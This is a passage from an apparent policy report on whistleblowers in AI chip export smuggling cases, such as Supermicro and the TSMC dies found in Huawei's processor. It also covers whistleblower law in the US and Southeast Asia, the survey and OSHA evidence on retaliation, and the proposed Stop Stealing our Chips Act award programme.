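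The authorities have not identified the sender. It may have been an employee, but a competitor, a former business partner or a bank officer could also have known enough to send the tip. The tip is good evidence that an anonymous report can start a large case. Because it is not publicly known whether the sender had an employer who could retaliate, the tip tells us nothing about retaliation.

### Huawei's chips and an outside laboratory

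TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US export rules. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights, which takes electronics apart to study them, found a TSMC-made die (the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits) in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. TechInsights told TSMC, which notified the US government and stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo to its list of companies that need a licence to receive controlled goods.

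Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, later reported that officials estimated TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. An order that large involves many employees. Engineers at TSMC worked with the design files, and account managers might have asked why a company best known for other products needed so many AI processors. Someone at the customer company presumably knew where the dies went. No employee of either company is publicly known to have reported the order before TechInsights opened the processor.

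Someone may still have raised a concern. An engineer, for example, could have asked a manager about the design and received a plausible answer. But the teardown shows a limit of relying on outsiders, since TechInsights could find the diversion only after Huawei had obtained the dies and put them in a product that TechInsights could buy.

### Customs officers and company checks

In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including Supermicro and Nvidia employees, in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reported that 74 of the servers reached China, most through Indonesia. Customs officers noticed irregularities and stopped the other 56, according to the Taiwanese news report *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人* (何, 2026).

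Prosecutors say an internal rule required staff to visit the customer's site for any purchase of more than eight high-end servers. They allege that the Nvidia manager responsible for releasing the chips helped the smugglers. A junior colleague with doubts about the customer might naturally have reported those doubts to him. Supermicro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrest of its two former employees.

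Company checks sometimes stop smuggling. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes three people who allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million through false buyers in Thailand. One company's compliance controls stopped the purchase, and a later order for 500 servers also failed. Whoever questioned the first order may have done as much to prevent smuggling as any whistleblower, but the public account does not identify them. Employees who block such orders rarely appear in court records because there is less to prosecute when the smuggling is prevented.

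### How Supermicro's checks allegedly failed

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, the Supermicro co-founder charged in March 2026, was a senior vice president and board member. His co-defendants were Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed sales in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments to a Southeast Asian customer on hold and began audits as the customer's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Gerut's *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (2026) and CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* give further details from the indictment.

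| Check | How the group allegedly got past it |
|---|---|
| Compliance staff held shipments | Liaw and Chang took steps to remove the holds, and the group pressed compliance staff to approve shipments |
| Supermicro needed to know that the customer had room for the servers | Chang helped produce false data-centre leases |
| Supermicro audited the customer in late 2024 | Chang arranged for a "friendly" Supermicro auditor |
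| Supermicro held a stricter audit in August 2025 | The group filled three warehouses with replicas, and the customer paid for the compliance worker's entertainment elsewhere during the audit |
| A BIS officer inspected the stock in December 2025 | Sun called himself "Michael" and claimed to work for the customer's law firm |

Sun told Liaw that the August audit had covered 2,107 units and gone smoothly. Liaw allegedly replied, "That's spectacular!", and he placed new orders within days.

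If these allegations are true, Supermicro's compliance team already suspected the customer, but the alleged organisers outranked the people who had to act on that suspicion. Better awareness among staff would therefore not have been enough. A team member who refused to release a shipment would have needed protection from retaliation by a board member. In California, section 1102.5 also protects employees who refuse to take part in a violation of law, so the team member would not have had to report it formally first.

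### What other people could have seen

Sales staff could see the orders from the customer, which was Supermicro's eleventh-largest by mid-2024. Liaw was in a hurry to ship before new US export restrictions took effect in May 2025. "We need to speed these up before May 13!" he allegedly wrote to one of the customer's executives. Rushing to beat a deadline can be legal, and many honest customers did the same, so a salesperson would have needed other evidence of smuggling, such as signs that the customer had nowhere to run the machines.

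The people who set up the replicas had better evidence. Sun expected to need about 100 workers, along with forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus from the hotel. Some may have thought they were moving ordinary stock, but others must have handled boxes of non-working machines. They were probably temporary workers in Southeast Asia with no connection to Supermicro, and few would have known that BIS existed or that it takes tips from abroad.

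In March 2025 an executive at the customer sent Liaw, the alleged leader of the scheme, a news article about chip smuggling and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Prosecutors say Liaw tried to reassure him and kept asking about orders. The executive may also have been protecting himself, since prosecutors accuse executives at the customer of preparing false records. Someone in his position could tell investigators more than almost anyone else, but he would want a lawyer and an agreement with prosecutors before he worried about his job.

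### What started the Supermicro investigation

The Justice Department credits the FBI and BIS with the investigation but does not say how it began. BIS inspected this customer in December 2025, three months before the charges. It may have done so because of a tip, the size of the customer's orders, or a routine programme. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun preparing the replicas for that inspection, but prosecutors have not said when they obtained the footage. Until they disclose more, the case is not evidence for or against the value of whistleblowers.

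Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and more may come out at his trial. The trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026), which appears to be the only source for the new date.

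On 8 December prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). It adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman, and alleges that the group supplied the Singapore-based company Megaspeed and its customers. Prosecutors accuse Shao of using his own companies to hide who was buying the servers. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Shao and Chang are both at large.

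Supermicro is not a defendant, and its chief executive says the accused deceived the company too. In 2006 the company pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai. It had set up an export-control programme before prosecutors brought those charges, so its staff had formal procedures to follow long before the alleged scheme began.

An investor has since sued Supermicro for allegedly concealing the China sales and its weak export controls, as Bloomberg Law's *Supermicro Investor Sues Over Affiliates’ AI Smuggling Charges* (2026) reported. The investor is making much the same argument that an employee who reported the diversion would need to make under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

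### Bob Luong's suit against Supermicro

Bob Luong, a strategy director who had joined Supermicro in 2012, filed an internal complaint in March 2022 about suspected fraud on investors. The complaint was unrelated to exports. He alleged that the company recorded millions of dollars in revenue before delivering the goods and deliberately shipped equipment with missing parts to improve its results. Supermicro put him on leave and dismissed him in April 2023. He sued the company and its chief executive, Charles Liang, for retaliation.

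Supermicro denies Luong's allegations. According to *Super Micro whistleblower doubles down on claim he was fired for complaining* (Gerut, 2024), the company says that human resources received a complaint in July 2022 that he had bullied two of his staff, and that he refused to take part in the investigation. The company says it found evidence that he had yelled and cursed at employees, and that he was often absent. His lawyer says he only asked for the chief financial officer to be present at his interview, and that the company questioned him about the bullying complaint instead of the accounting.

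Luong's reports fit Sarbanes-Oxley closely, because a listed company that records revenue too early may be misleading its shareholders. A special committee of Supermicro's board later reviewed nine million documents and rejected the concerns of the company's former auditor, Ernst & Young. Even if Luong was also mistaken about the accounts, his belief could have been reasonable when he complained.

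Linking the complaint to the dismissal will be harder for him. They were 13 months apart, which is a long gap, and the bullying complaint came in between. Under the contributing-factor test, he could still win even if the bullying complaint was genuine. The date of the first complaint about his conduct could be important evidence for either side.

In December 2024 Luong's lawyers asked the federal court to lift a stay so they could file an amended complaint. No court had yet decided whether Luong's dismissal was retaliation. The Justice Department had meanwhile opened an investigation into Supermicro after a former employee made accounting allegations. Gerut does not name the employee in her account of the investigation, but the description fits Luong.

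An engineer who reported diverted servers could use parts of Luong's case as a model. Luong worked for a publicly traded company, complained internally in a way that left a record, and described a harm to investors.

### The law for staff at resellers in Asia

Most of the alleged diversions passed through Southeast Asia or Taiwan, where US employment law rarely covers local staff. Their protection depends mainly on local law, which differs considerably among Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan.

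| | Singapore | Malaysia | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| General whistleblower law | None | Whistleblower Protection Act 2010 | A 2025 act, for government bodies and state-controlled organisations only |
| Report to a manager at a private reseller | No specific protection | Not covered | No specific protection |
| Report to a local authority | Some laws keep the source confidential | Confidentiality, immunity and a ban on retaliation | No general ban on retaliation in the private sector |
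| Ordinary dismissal law | The employer may usually dismiss with notice | The employer needs just cause | The employer needs a ground listed in law |

A Singaporean employee has only a month to challenge a wrongful dismissal. If the employer gives notice and no reason, the authorities generally presume that the dismissal was not wrongful, and the employee must then produce evidence of the real motive. This makes anonymity especially valuable in Singapore. If the 2025 tipster was an employee, it may help explain why they chose to remain anonymous.

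Singapore also requires people to tell the authorities if they suspect, through their work, that property is the proceeds of a serious crime. An accounts clerk who sees strange payments for servers may therefore have to file a report. Doing so does not breach a duty of confidentiality, and the law protects her from a claim that she broke her contract, but it does not stop her employer from dismissing her with notice.

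Malaysia offers the most protection to an employee who reports to the right agency. Its whistleblower act covers reports of any criminal offence to an agency with investigative powers, including the police and customs. An agency can withdraw the protection if the whistleblower took part in the misconduct, which is a serious risk for warehouse staff who have already packed an illegal shipment. An employee who told only her manager can still challenge her dismissal under ordinary employment law within 60 days, and the employer has to justify the dismissal regardless of what she reported.

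Taiwan's whistleblower act took effect in July 2025, but it doesn't cover private companies such as TSMC or the local offices of Nvidia and Supermicro. Their employees have to rely on the general rule that employers need a lawful ground to dismiss someone. That rule helps when an employer invents a reason for a dismissal, but it does less to protect whistleblowers from being demoted or from colleagues in a small industry who tell other companies not to hire them.

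What the employee reports also matters. Prosecutors charged breach of trust and forgery in the Taiwanese server case, and fraud in Singapore. A reseller's employee who writes to the local police that "these servers need a US licence" may not be describing a local crime. It would be better to attach the false end-user statement, because forging or lying in such a document can be illegal regardless of the export rules.

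### Why there may be no retaliation suits over chip exports

No one who reported AI chip smuggling appears to have filed a public retaliation suit. Smith's case against Coupang is similar, but it concerned a retailer's dealings with Iran. Because so few reports of chip smuggling are known, the lack of lawsuits is weak evidence of how employers behave.

Some reports to BIS may have stayed secret, as intended. An employer who never learns who contacted BIS cannot retaliate for it, so in those cases the lack of a lawsuit means that secrecy protected the whistleblower.

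Many potential whistleblowers also have reasons not to sue. The workers who relabelled chips in New Jersey had helped commit the crime they could have reported, and a lawsuit would have required them to describe their part in it under oath. At a small company, the person who handles complaints may be the smuggler. Fortune (2025) describes a US distributor licensed to sell Nvidia chips whose chief executive and sole owner, Raymond, was one of four people indicted in Florida. An employee fired by such an owner might win her case but find that the company had closed or that the government had seized its money.

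Weak legal protection probably keeps other disputes out of court. A lawyer paid a share of the award has little reason to represent a clerk in Texas whose report no statute protects. Lawyers who do take such cases will base them on a statute that applies, so a lawsuit about diverted servers might appear in court records as a dispute over securities fraud or workplace policy. A search for export cases could miss it.

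The deadline for a retaliation complaint can also pass before criminal charges become public. In the New Jersey case, agents removed the chips on 13 May 2025, but the criminal complaints against Yuan and Gong were not filed until late November and early December, and both were sealed at first. If an employee of a listed company had lost her job on the day of the raid, her 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint would have been 9 November, before she could read the government's evidence and perhaps before she knew there was a criminal case.

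## Surveys, case collections and complaint statistics

Nobody knows how many people at AI companies or chip distributors have reported misconduct, or what share of them faced retaliation. Researchers have instead studied well-known whistleblowers from other industries, surveyed people who work with AI, and counted retaliation complaints. The results seem at first to conflict, because most of the well-known whistleblowers suffered retaliation, but the Labor Department upholds only about 1% of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints.

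### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) is meant to help governments design a whistleblower office for AI. Beri and Baker drew the 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers from Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a Washington nonprofit that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Nearly three-quarters happened in the United States.

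Beri and Baker usually spent one and a half to three hours per case reading interviews and news reports. They filled in 58 fields about the person, the employer, the wrongdoing, the report and the motive. They recorded a question as unclear and gave a range when the sources did not settle it. They found retaliation in 17 cases and could not tell in three others, so the rate is between 57% and 67%, depending on how many of those three people suffered retaliation.

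| What happened to the whistleblower | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career barely changed | 23–40% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |

Fewer than a third of these people were unjustly dismissed, so a count of dismissals would miss much of the harm. Those whose careers benefited include Erin Brockovich, who exposed wrongdoing by the utility Pacific Gas and Electric but did not work there, so the company could not dismiss her.

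At least 26 of the 30 appeared to have a moral motive. At least ten had a grudge and eight had a financial motive, often alongside the moral one. Whistleblowers have a reason to present themselves as principled, so Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several people's accounts. They also cite Kesselheim and colleagues (2010), who found that 26 whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical industry were driven mainly by integrity, justice and altruism. That study may have the same bias, because the whistleblowers described their own motives.

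Only four of the 30 whistleblowers are known to have sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, who leaked classified documents, later lost it. Beri and Baker think anonymous whistleblowers are probably more common than this, because reporters prefer stories with a named person.

Thirty cases is a small sample. Even if the lists were representative of whistleblowers in general, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of retaliation would run from about 39% to 81%. The lists are probably not representative, because a person whose employer thanked them for a warning has little reason to contact a nonprofit that helps whistleblowers. Beri and Baker also note that every case involves someone whose report succeeded. At least 90% of the people in their sample worked for the organisation they reported, whereas the SEC reported that 62% of its whistleblowers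 were insiders. Beri and Baker call these results compatible, but the gap is another sign that famous cases are unusual.

### Which recommendations the cases support

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations. The 30 cases support some of them much better than others.

| Recommendation | Evidence from the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Pay whistleblowers a large share of the penalty | Weak: eight people had a financial motive, but only four used a legal process that could have paid them |
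| Set penalties higher than the gain from breaking the law | None; the argument comes from economic theory |
| Ban retaliation, and ideally enforce the ban proactively | Good evidence that retaliation is common, none on whether bans reduce it |
| Offer witness protection after threats of violence | Four people received death threats, three of them employees of private companies |
| Accept anonymous tips | Weak: four people sought anonymity |
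| Use cybersecurity to protect whistleblowers' identities | Weak: two of those four lost their anonymity |
| Give the office enough staff and money | Indirect: at least 12 people doubted that anyone would act on their report |
| Publicise the programme | None |
| Build trust in it | Fair, for the same reason as staffing |
| Offer advice to potential whistleblowers | Indirect: Beri and Baker's impression is that many were highly distressed |

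Beri and Baker's case collection mainly lacks a comparison with people who stayed silent. They gathered some information about colleagues who did not report, but found it too patchy to publish. At least 13 of the 30 whistleblowers feared retaliation and reported anyway. The cases therefore can't show whether a ban on retaliation, or a reward, would have persuaded anyone else to report.

### Cases from inside technology companies

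AIWI's case collection is closer to the AI industry. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22. Six involve named people, and 16 involve anonymous sources who spoke to journalists. The named people include Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal documents from Facebook.

All six first tried to raise the matter inside the company, and each time the company changed something afterwards. Three later founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company they warned about. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but remains unemployed.

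These cases are not evidence that companies usually respond when someone speaks up. AIWI chose them from a longer list, and warnings that changed nothing are less likely to become well-documented stories. AIWI also did not ask the companies for their side.

The 16 anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026. Six concern OpenAI and five xAI. AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting now far outpaces public disclosure, which is plausible but hard to establish from a hand-picked collection. Some cases are only loosely about whistleblowing. One is the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic lift restrictions on military use, which was a dispute between a company and its customer, though some engineers raised concerns about it internally.

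According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to compare news stories based on leaks with what particular employees could have seen. If that is accurate, an employee who anonymously gives a journalist a document may be easier to identify at an AI company than the older cases suggest.

### What AI staff say about speaking up

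AIWI designed a survey with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It is the survey best suited to measuring fear at frontier developers, but AIWI was still collecting answers in June 2026 and does not appear to have published results. The questions cover which concerns staff could raise, how they would raise them and what stops them. Respondents do not have to name their employer, and AIWI says it will not rank companies.

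It is difficult to check that anonymous respondents work at these companies. AIWI plans to include trivial questions that only an insider could answer and to look for inconsistent responses. It promises to collect no metadata, yet says it will monitor metadata on how people complete the survey. Cautious employees may notice this contradiction and decline to take part, and those with a grievance may be more eager than most to respond.

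So far, the evidence from frontier developers consists mostly of interviews. AIWI's appeal, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, reports that many current and former employees did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One insider felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". The appeal gives no percentage for either view, and AIWI published the quotes as part of a campaign for change.

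Companies describe their systems more favourably. Four developers told the Future of Life Institute that their policies protect people who report in good faith, even if they are not certain that a violation occurred. If this is true, the policies may still do little for employees who have never seen them.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey of a broader group of AI workers. Of those surveyed, 82% had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity. If the 42% refers only to people who had stayed silent, about a third of the whole sample kept quiet for fear of being blacklisted.

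The question behind the 82% covered concerns about a product's capabilities or accuracy as well as about danger, so someone who let an exaggerated sales claim pass would count. The sample may also lean towards people who were already worried, since 72% said they would support a memorandum to pause AI capability work.

AI workers had reason to be careful when the survey came out in October. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that month, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute.

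Fear is less widespread in a larger survey of 2,400 executives and employees, which seems to cover companies in general and not just AI developers. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports that fear of retaliation made three in ten employees feel unsafe telling their employer about AI that behaved harmfully or unethically, while 90% of executives believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns. Executives can be right that most employees are comfortable, but those who believe there is no problem are unlikely to look for the employees who are not.

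Interviews can explain what people mean by a professional cost. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the interview study described in the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*, found that engineers understood and cared about the ethical problems, but worked in organisations that did not reward them for acting on these concerns. A worker can lose out this way even if no single decision would be recognised by a court as retaliation.

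### Employees who exposed corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines who revealed the 216 reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed fewer than a fifth of them. Journalists and industry regulators also played an important part, and no single group revealed most of the frauds.

In Dyck and colleagues' study, 82% of the employees whose names became public said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties because of what they revealed. This is higher than Beri and Baker's figure, even though Dyck and colleagues did not choose people from lists of famous whistleblowers. One likely reason is that the 82% excludes employees who stayed anonymous, who would have been harder to punish.

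The 82% figure also relies on the employees' own allegations and covers a few dozen people at most, since employees revealed fewer than a fifth of 216 frauds. Most of the period studied came before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made this kind of retaliation illegal, so the figure is a poor guide to how employers behave now.

### How Sarbanes-Oxley complaints end

An employee who wants to use section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act must first complain to OSHA. OSHA publishes the results by statute. The table totals the figures for fiscal years 2018 to 2023, the newest breakdown on OSHA's website as of May 2026.

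| Result | Sarbanes-Oxley complaints | Complaints under all statutes |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found merit | 9 (1%) | 203 (1%) |
| Settled | 156 (19%) | 4,570 (24%) |
| Dismissed | 466 (58%) | 10,808 (57%) |
| Moved to federal court | 89 (11%) | 325 (2%) |
| Withdrawn | 83 (10%) | 3,097 (16%) |
| Total | 803 | 19,003 |

OSHA counts both merit findings and settlements as positive outcomes for the worker. On that basis, 21% of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints succeeded, nearly all through settlement. When OSHA ruled for one side, it ruled for the employee in about 1 of every 53 cases.

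OSHA classes 124 of the settlements as "settled other", which Safety News Alert's *More companies in violation of whistleblower laws* describes as settlements that followed a referral to another authority. OSHA's figures do not give the amounts, so a settlement could mean a year's pay or little more than a neutral reference.

More Sarbanes-Oxley complaints move to federal court because the act, unlike many of the other statutes, lets employees go there after 180 days without a final decision. OSHA's statistics do not include the outcomes of these cases, so an employee who later wins a large verdict is still counted only as having left OSHA's process.

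A dismissed complaint does not prove that the employer did nothing wrong. The Labor Department's Inspector General audited OSHA's investigations under three laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley, for the 12 months to October 2009. According to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program*, about 80% of the investigations fell short on at least one of eight essential steps. OSHA may have improved after the audit, but its staff has shrunk since 2023.

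Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, a note by a law firm that advises employers, puts the full-time staff of the Department of Labor's whistleblower programme at 145 in 2023 and 114 in 2025. Over the same period, new complaints rose from 3,243 to 3,352 a year, or from about 22 per employee to 29.

The department has proposed moving 38 of those 114 people to a new Office of Civil Rights, which would take over every statute except the general workplace safety law. Those statutes account for about 30% of complaints, or roughly 1,000 a year, so each of the 38 would handle about 26 a year. By that ratio, Sarbanes-Oxley complaints would get no less attention than now, but the new office would also have other duties, and changing investigators could delay open cases.

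### One employee's rough odds

Suppose an engineer at a publicly traded server maker reports that a customer has lied about where its servers are going. The company dismisses her, and she complains to OSHA within the 180-day deadline. If she knows nothing else about her chances, she can start from the 803 past decisions:

- 165 ended in a merit finding or a settlement, so her chance of one of these is 165 ÷ 803, or about 21%.
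- 89 went to federal court. If every one of those employees had eventually won or settled, the figure would rise to 254 ÷ 803, or about 32%.
- If none of them had, it would stay at 21%.

Her chance of getting something is therefore roughly between one in five and one in three, before counting appeals. An employee can take a dismissed complaint to a judge, then a review board and finally the courts. OSHA's *29 CFR Part 1992 (AMLA Interim Final Rule)* (2025) sets out the same stages for money-laundering complaints. Some of the 466 dismissed complaints may have succeeded on appeal, which would raise her odds.

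An engineer's evidence matters more than these averages, because the 803 complaints include some from people who missed the deadline, reported something the act does not cover or had given their employer good reason to dismiss them. An engineer with a strong recent review and a dated email about fraud should do better than the average, though she would probably do worse if the email mentioned only a missing export licence.

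She should also be careful about using the 21% to decide whether to accept a settlement. The engineer in the earlier example needed at least a 26% chance of winning in full to turn down $70,000, but most of the 21% are settlements, perhaps for less than that. The odds also don't include the cost of a lawyer, the months without pay or the effect of a public dispute on her next job application.

The 21% is also a poor measure of how the law works for everyone who suffers retaliation, because it leaves out those who never complain to OSHA. Suppose that only 30 of every 100 employees who suffer retaliation complain (an invented number). If 21% of those 30 succeed, about six of the original 100 get something from the process.

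### Why the numbers are so far apart

Much of the difference comes from who gets counted. Imagine that 1,000 people report misconduct and 100 of them suffer retaliation. Dismissals are newsworthy, so suppose that 15% of those 100 become well known, compared with 1% of the other 900. That gives 15 well-known whistleblowers who suffered retaliation and nine who did not. A researcher who studied only those 24 people would find a retaliation rate of 63%, in the middle of Beri and Baker's range, although the true rate was 10%.

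These numbers are invented, and the true rate could be much higher than 10%. They only show that the famous cases cannot rule out a low rate. The more publicity depends on harm, the more a sample of famous cases overstates the rate of harm.

Surveys on AI mostly measure fear and silence rather than retaliation itself, and both can be widespread even where retaliation is rare. A single dismissal may frighten thousands of employees who hear about it. Fear can also keep retaliation figures low, because people who keep quiet give their employer nothing to punish. Employees' answers about past retaliation can also be wrong, since some will blame a deserved bad review on having reported a concern, and others will never learn why they missed a promotion.

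Complaint figures cover the fewest people. In fiscal 2023, OSHA took on 106 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints from employees and contractors across all the country's listed companies. The figures may leave out people whose complaints fail OSHA's screening before an investigation, as well as those who settle privately, find another job quickly or do not know the law exists. A low success rate among those who file may reflect weak complaints, weak investigations or a demanding law, and the totals do not separate these causes.

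### What carries over to AI companies

The order in which people report is probably similar at AI companies and elsewhere. Half of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers first told someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% ended up reporting to someone outside it. Beri and Baker found the same move from internal to external reporting in earlier research by Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2019), and AIWI's six named cases also follow this pattern. A law such as Dodd-Frank, which protects only people who have already reported to the SEC, therefore doesn't protect many employees when they first speak up.

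The finding that retaliation often stops short of dismissal also seems likely to hold, since AIWI's interviewees expect the same. This is a reason to prefer laws that define harm broadly, as OSHA does.

The 57–67% rate should not be applied to AI companies, because the median organisation in the sample had about 38,000 employees, 43% of the cases concerned governments, and the most recent case dates from 2020. At least one case resembles a dispute over AI safety. OceanGate dismissed David Lochridge in 2018 after he warned that its Titan submersible was unsafe, and five people died in the vessel in 2023. A single case is not enough to estimate how common such disputes are.

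The Sarbanes-Oxley figures are relevant to staff at listed companies such as Meta if their concern involves fraud or a breach of securities rules. A researcher who reports only that a model is dangerous would have worse odds than the 21%, because the act does not cover her report. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and has no comparable record yet.

AI companies hold better data than any outsider could collect, including how many people used their internal channels, what those people reported and whether they were still employed a year later. AIWI has asked companies to publish statistics on use and outcomes, but as of December 2025 OpenAI had not committed to doing so, according to Transformer. Large developers should already be doing much of the counting for SB 53's quarterly summaries.

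### What is missing for distributors

Almost none of this evidence covers small chip resellers. Dyck and colleagues studied large companies, section 806 applies mainly to listed ones, and AIWI's survey is open only to staff at six AI developers. In Beri and Baker's sample, the closest match to a reseller's workers may be the 20–33% of whistleblowers who had taken part in the wrongdoing themselves, as many warehouse workers in smuggling cases have. Beri and Baker suggest offering S visas, which the United States gives to foreign informants, to people who report from abroad. That could help a packer in Malaysia who fears for her safety, but the 30 cases don't show how well it would work.

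Some employees of private resellers can file complaints under the Anti-Money Laundering Act, but OSHA decided only 21 complaints under it from fiscal 2021 to 2023. OSHA dismissed 11 and upheld none. Employees withdrew seven and settled three. These numbers are too small to usefully estimate a complaint's chance of success, and most of the complaints probably had nothing to do with exports.

There is no official count of retaliation against people who report export violations, because ECRA does not forbid it and no agency handles such complaints. A shipping clerk fired for reporting diverted servers would appear in OSHA's figures only after complaining under another statute, and OSHA would list the complaint as a fraud or money-laundering case.

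## Paying people who report export violations

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would fill two gaps in ECRA by paying export whistleblowers a share of the fine and letting them sue an employer that retaliates. The Senate passed the bill on 20 May 2026, but it had not become law by early December. Its sponsors modelled it on the reward programme that the SEC has run since 2011, so the SEC's record is the most direct evidence of how it might work.

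### Who could collect an award

The bill that the U.S. Senate passed defines a whistleblower as any individual who gives the Commerce Department information about a possible export violation, regardless of nationality or whether they work for the violator. It excludes federal employees who provide information as part of their jobs and anyone on any of three government blacklists.

Under this bill, the information must be "original", meaning that it comes from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis and the department does not already have it from another source. The whistleblower must also volunteer it before any official asks. A large award could therefore depend on whether the representative in the New Jersey warehouse case called the agents or only answered their questions. The Virginia IT worker would not qualify, because agents approached the worker.

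Because analysis counts, outsiders could also earn awards. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that supports the bill, gives the example of the TSMC dies in Huawei's processor in its brief *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*. If TSMC had to pay a $1 billion fine, the people who discovered the dies could have received $300 million. But they would have had to report to the Commerce Department themselves, not just to TSMC.

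The bill does not expressly exclude people who took part in the smuggling, but it bars awards for information that someone obtained by committing a crime. A worker who learned of a diversion by relabelling the boxes might therefore be ineligible for an award. The bill also gives her no immunity from prosecution.

### What happens to a tip

The Commerce Department, which would run the programme through BIS, would have to open a secure online portal within 120 days of the bill becoming law. People could report anonymously, with or without a lawyer. But BIS could require a whistleblower's name before paying her, and it could pay only for information submitted under penalty of perjury. Someone who sends an unsigned report without a lawyer may therefore stay anonymous but lose the award. BIS could adopt the arrangement used in the SEC's programme, where anonymous whistleblowers sign a sworn form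 and leave it with their lawyer.

BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if so, open a formal investigation. Smugglers can move faster than that, and in New Jersey the agents had only two days' notice. Nothing in the bill stops BIS from acting sooner, but it could meet the deadline and still be too late to stop a shipment leaving the following week.

The version introduced in the U.S. Senate in April 2025 would also have required BIS to finish most investigations within 180 days and to update the whistleblower every 30 days. The version that passed requires BIS only to finish within a "reasonable amount of time" and to give an update every 90 days. BIS could leave out of these updates anything that might compromise an investigation, including whether one exists, so a whistleblower could wait years and learn very little.

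The department could not reveal a whistleblower's identity unless it had to do so to a defendant in a public case. But it could share identifying information with other agencies, including foreign police, if they gave whatever assurances of confidentiality it considered appropriate. A salesperson in Southeast Asia whose employer has friends in the local police could therefore have good reason to consult a lawyer before giving her name.

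### Compliance staff and the 120-day exception

The bill generally bars compliance staff from collecting awards for violations they are paid to find. The bar covers directors and officers who handle legal violations, employees of "an entity that conducts compliance or internal audits", and outside accountants on certain jobs. It is unclear whether "entity" means only an outside firm or also a company's own compliance department. In-house staff would be safer assuming the bar covers them.

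The bill has three exceptions to the bar:

- The whistleblower told a supervisor, the audit committee, or the chief legal or compliance officer at least 120 days earlier.
- She reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation into the misconduct.
- She reasonably believed that she had to report in order to stop conduct likely to cause significant financial harm.

The exception for financial harm suits securities fraud better than smuggling, because a Chinese military institute that pays full price for its servers may cause no financial harm to anyone. The exception for obstruction is more useful. If the allegations about Supermicro are true, an auditor who recognised the dummy servers in the warehouse could have used it to argue that she did not have to wait 120 days.

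As drafted, the exceptions also cover information someone obtained by committing a crime. A person who hacked into a customer's email could tell her supervisor, wait 120 days and claim an award. IAPS suggests limiting the exceptions to compliance staff and others whose jobs would otherwise disqualify them.

### How much BIS could pay, and the $1 million threshold

BIS "may" pay a whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the fine it collects. The word "may" means that someone who meets every condition still has no clear right to be paid. BIS would set the amount by how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was, and people who reported jointly would split the award equally.

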